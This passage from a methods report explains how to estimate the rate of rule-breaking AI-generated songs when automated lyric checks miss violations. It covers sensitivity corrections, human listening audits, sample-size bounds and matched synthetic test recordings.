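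When violations are very rare, the correction becomes unreliable. In the earlier example of a service where one song in 1,000 breaks the rules, a check with 98% specificity flags about 2.1% of songs. If the evaluator measured the specificity as 98.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. The estimate would be zero if the measured specificity were 97.9%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for a rare kind of case, deals with this problem by applying the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out. About 78% of those reports were real cases. A music evaluator could likewise apply the correction only to songs from prompts that ask for hateful lyrics. Listeners would need to check the remaining songs separately.

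Sensitivity also has to be measured on the same unit as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer-service-style agents, reports such a mismatch in its own illustration. For songs, the mistake would be to combine per-line sensitivity with a per-song flagged rate. If a check has a 40% chance of catching each violating line, independently of the others, it catches 78% of songs that contain three such lines (1 − 0.6³). With 3% of songs flagged and 99% specificity, using 40% instead of 78% would give an estimated true rate of 5.1% instead of 2.6%.

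### Dense and sparse vocals need separate figures

Whisper omitted two-thirds of the words in backing vocals, which suggests that a check that works well on one singer with a guitar may miss most violations in a choir. If an evaluator measures the check's sensitivity only on simple arrangements, a generator that produces dense vocals will look safer than it is.

For example, suppose that 5% of the songs from two generators break the rules, and that the check has a specificity of 99% on both. Its sensitivity is 80% on the first generator's sparse vocals and 40% on the second's dense ones:

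| Vocals | Flagged rate | Corrected with 80% sensitivity | Corrected with the right sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 4.95% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Dense | 2.95% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

If an evaluator uses the same sensitivity for both generators, the second seems half as harmful as the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that, in general, reusing one labelled set for several models requires the judge to be equally accurate on all of them. An evaluator can't assume equal accuracy for singing.

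Within one generator, the evaluator can also sort songs by the number of voices and the loudness of the accompaniment, correct the rate in each group, and average the corrected rates, weighted by group size. Specificity may vary too, since long instrumental breaks make hallucinated text more likely.

For some groups, the tool's errors may be too large to correct. If sensitivity on screamed vocals is 5% and specificity is 97%, the formula's denominator is 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 50 percentage points. People would have to listen to those songs instead.

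Hao and colleagues recommend comparing a measurement's accuracy across social groups, which they call "measure the measurements". For audio, that means at least checking sensitivity by language, accent and genre.

### Listening audits

In a listening audit, people judge a sample of songs by ear. The sample has to include songs that the check didn't flag, because listening only to flagged songs reveals false alarms but not misses.

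Suppose a check flags 300 of 10,000 songs. Listeners review all 300 and find 203 violations. They also review a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,700 songs that passed and find 14 violations, which implies about 136 among all 9,700 (14 × 9.7). The estimated total is 339 violations, or 3.4% of all songs, and the check's sensitivity is about 60% (203 / 339). This method doesn't require assuming the check's sensitivity, but because the sample contained only 14 violations, the 3.4% estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way.

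People have to do this work because software such as Shekar and López-Espejo's system can't yet reliably predict how many sung words listeners will catch. Three people listening to 1,300 three-minute songs would need 195 hours in total.

Several people should hear each song before they see its lyrics, because anyone who has read a line is more likely to hear it. They should first write down the words they hear, then decide whether the song breaks the rules. Afterwards they can read the lyrics and listen again. The first round shows what a new listener would notice, and the second shows what a fan reading the lyrics would notice. The written lyrics may also be wrong, as the corrections in Jam-ALT showed.

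Evaluators can borrow two precautions from the Cadenza listening test. Roa-Dabike and colleagues made sure that nobody heard two versions of the same excerpt, since hearing the first would help with the second. They also replaced thirteen seemingly careless listeners, who had each reported hearing no words in 40 or more of their 100 clips. Those thirteen averaged 48 such clips, while their replacements averaged 19. In a safety audit, listeners who give up this easily make the generator look safer.

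Evaluators can also check that people listened to the whole song. Music Arena, the song-comparison website run by Kim and colleagues, records when users play and pause each track, and lets them vote after four seconds of each. Four seconds may be enough to pick a favourite, but an audit should require the full song, because one line in the last chorus can break the rules.

Listeners will disagree, sometimes about the words and sometimes about whether the words are a violation. Lee and colleagues' method treats the human label as correct and assumes that a fixed procedure has settled any disagreement. But a majority vote hides how uncertain the result is. If, for example, all three listeners object to 2% of songs, at least two object to 3.4%, and at least one objects to 5%, the evaluator should publish all three figures. Mixing in a few songs with known violations would also show how many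 violations the listeners miss.

### How many songs are enough?

If a fraction *r* of songs contain violations, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen songs is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is one in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an evaluator who finds no violations in 3,000 songs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. In general, when an evaluator finds no violations in n songs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

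That limit assumes that listeners would recognise every violation. If a check with a sensitivity of *Se* does the work instead, the limit rises to 3 / (n × Se):

| Sensitivity | Upper limit after no violations in 3,000 songs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 600 |
| 40% | 1 in 400 |
| 20% | 1 in 200 |

The bottom row is close to the situation in *Catching One in Five*, where the automated judge caught roughly a fifth of the failures and flagged nothing in one batch. The correction formula can't recover the true rate from a flagged rate of zero. The evaluator can still set an upper limit on the true rate, but only if they have measured the judge's sensitivity separately.

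The songs also have to be independent. If an evaluator makes four songs from each of 750 prompts, the four songs from a prompt may all be harmful or all be harmless. In the worst case, the sample gives no more information than 750 independent songs, and the limit is one in 250. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers, with all their reviews, to calculate the margin of error. A music evaluator could resample whole prompts.

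Even a rate of one in 1,000 may not be reassuring, since it meant 90 violating tracks a day in the earlier example. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample, so 3,000 songs from ordinary requests are weak evidence of what a determined user could produce.

### A test set that changes one thing at a time

Random samples show how often a generator produces harmful songs, but not why a check misses them. To find the cause, an evaluator needs recordings of the same lyrics that differ in only one respect. Benchmarks such as AudioSafetyBench don't include such recordings for singing.

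Asking a song generator for "the same song without drums" won't work, because the new version may also have a different melody and voice. A singing synthesiser that follows a written score gives the evaluator more control:

1. Write pairs of lyrics that differ only in the words that break the rules.
2. Have the synthesiser sing each lyric with and without melisma, keeping the length of every syllable the same.
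3. Make a copy of each recording with a second voice in harmony.
4. Make a copy of each result with accompaniment at a fixed volume.
5. Have people confirm that the voice sang the intended words.

This produces eight versions of every lyric, one for each combination of accompaniment, melisma and harmony. A hundred pairs would give 1,600 recordings. In another set, the second voice could sing different words, to test whether the check catches a violation that only a backing singer sings.

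Dai and colleagues use the same principle to make training data. They copy the recipe for a sound scene and change only one factor, such as the order of two events. They also keep the separate tracks and the random seed where possible, so they know exactly what is in the finished recording.

Matched recordings make small effects easier to detect. Suppose the check catches 85 of 100 harmful lyrics without accompaniment and 70 with it. Because the lyrics are the same, the evaluator can compare the results song by song. If the check caught 18 lyrics only without accompaniment and 3 only with it, the evaluator can listen to those 21 songs. The evaluator can also count errors by type, as *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* does for backing vocals and vocables.

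The combinations matter because the effects may not simply add up. If the check catches 90 lyrics sung plainly, 80 with accompaniment, 80 with harmony and only 40 with both, it misses 10 more with each difficulty alone but 50 more with the two together. Testing each difficulty separately would not reveal the larger loss.

To correct a real flagged rate, the evaluator has to average the sensitivities for the eight versions, weighting each by how often violating songs of that kind occur. A simple average would weight them equally because each makes up an eighth of the test set, but songs with accompaniment are far more common in actual use than unaccompanied ones. The evaluator then has to confirm the result on real generated songs, because synthetic mixes can be easier to transcribe.
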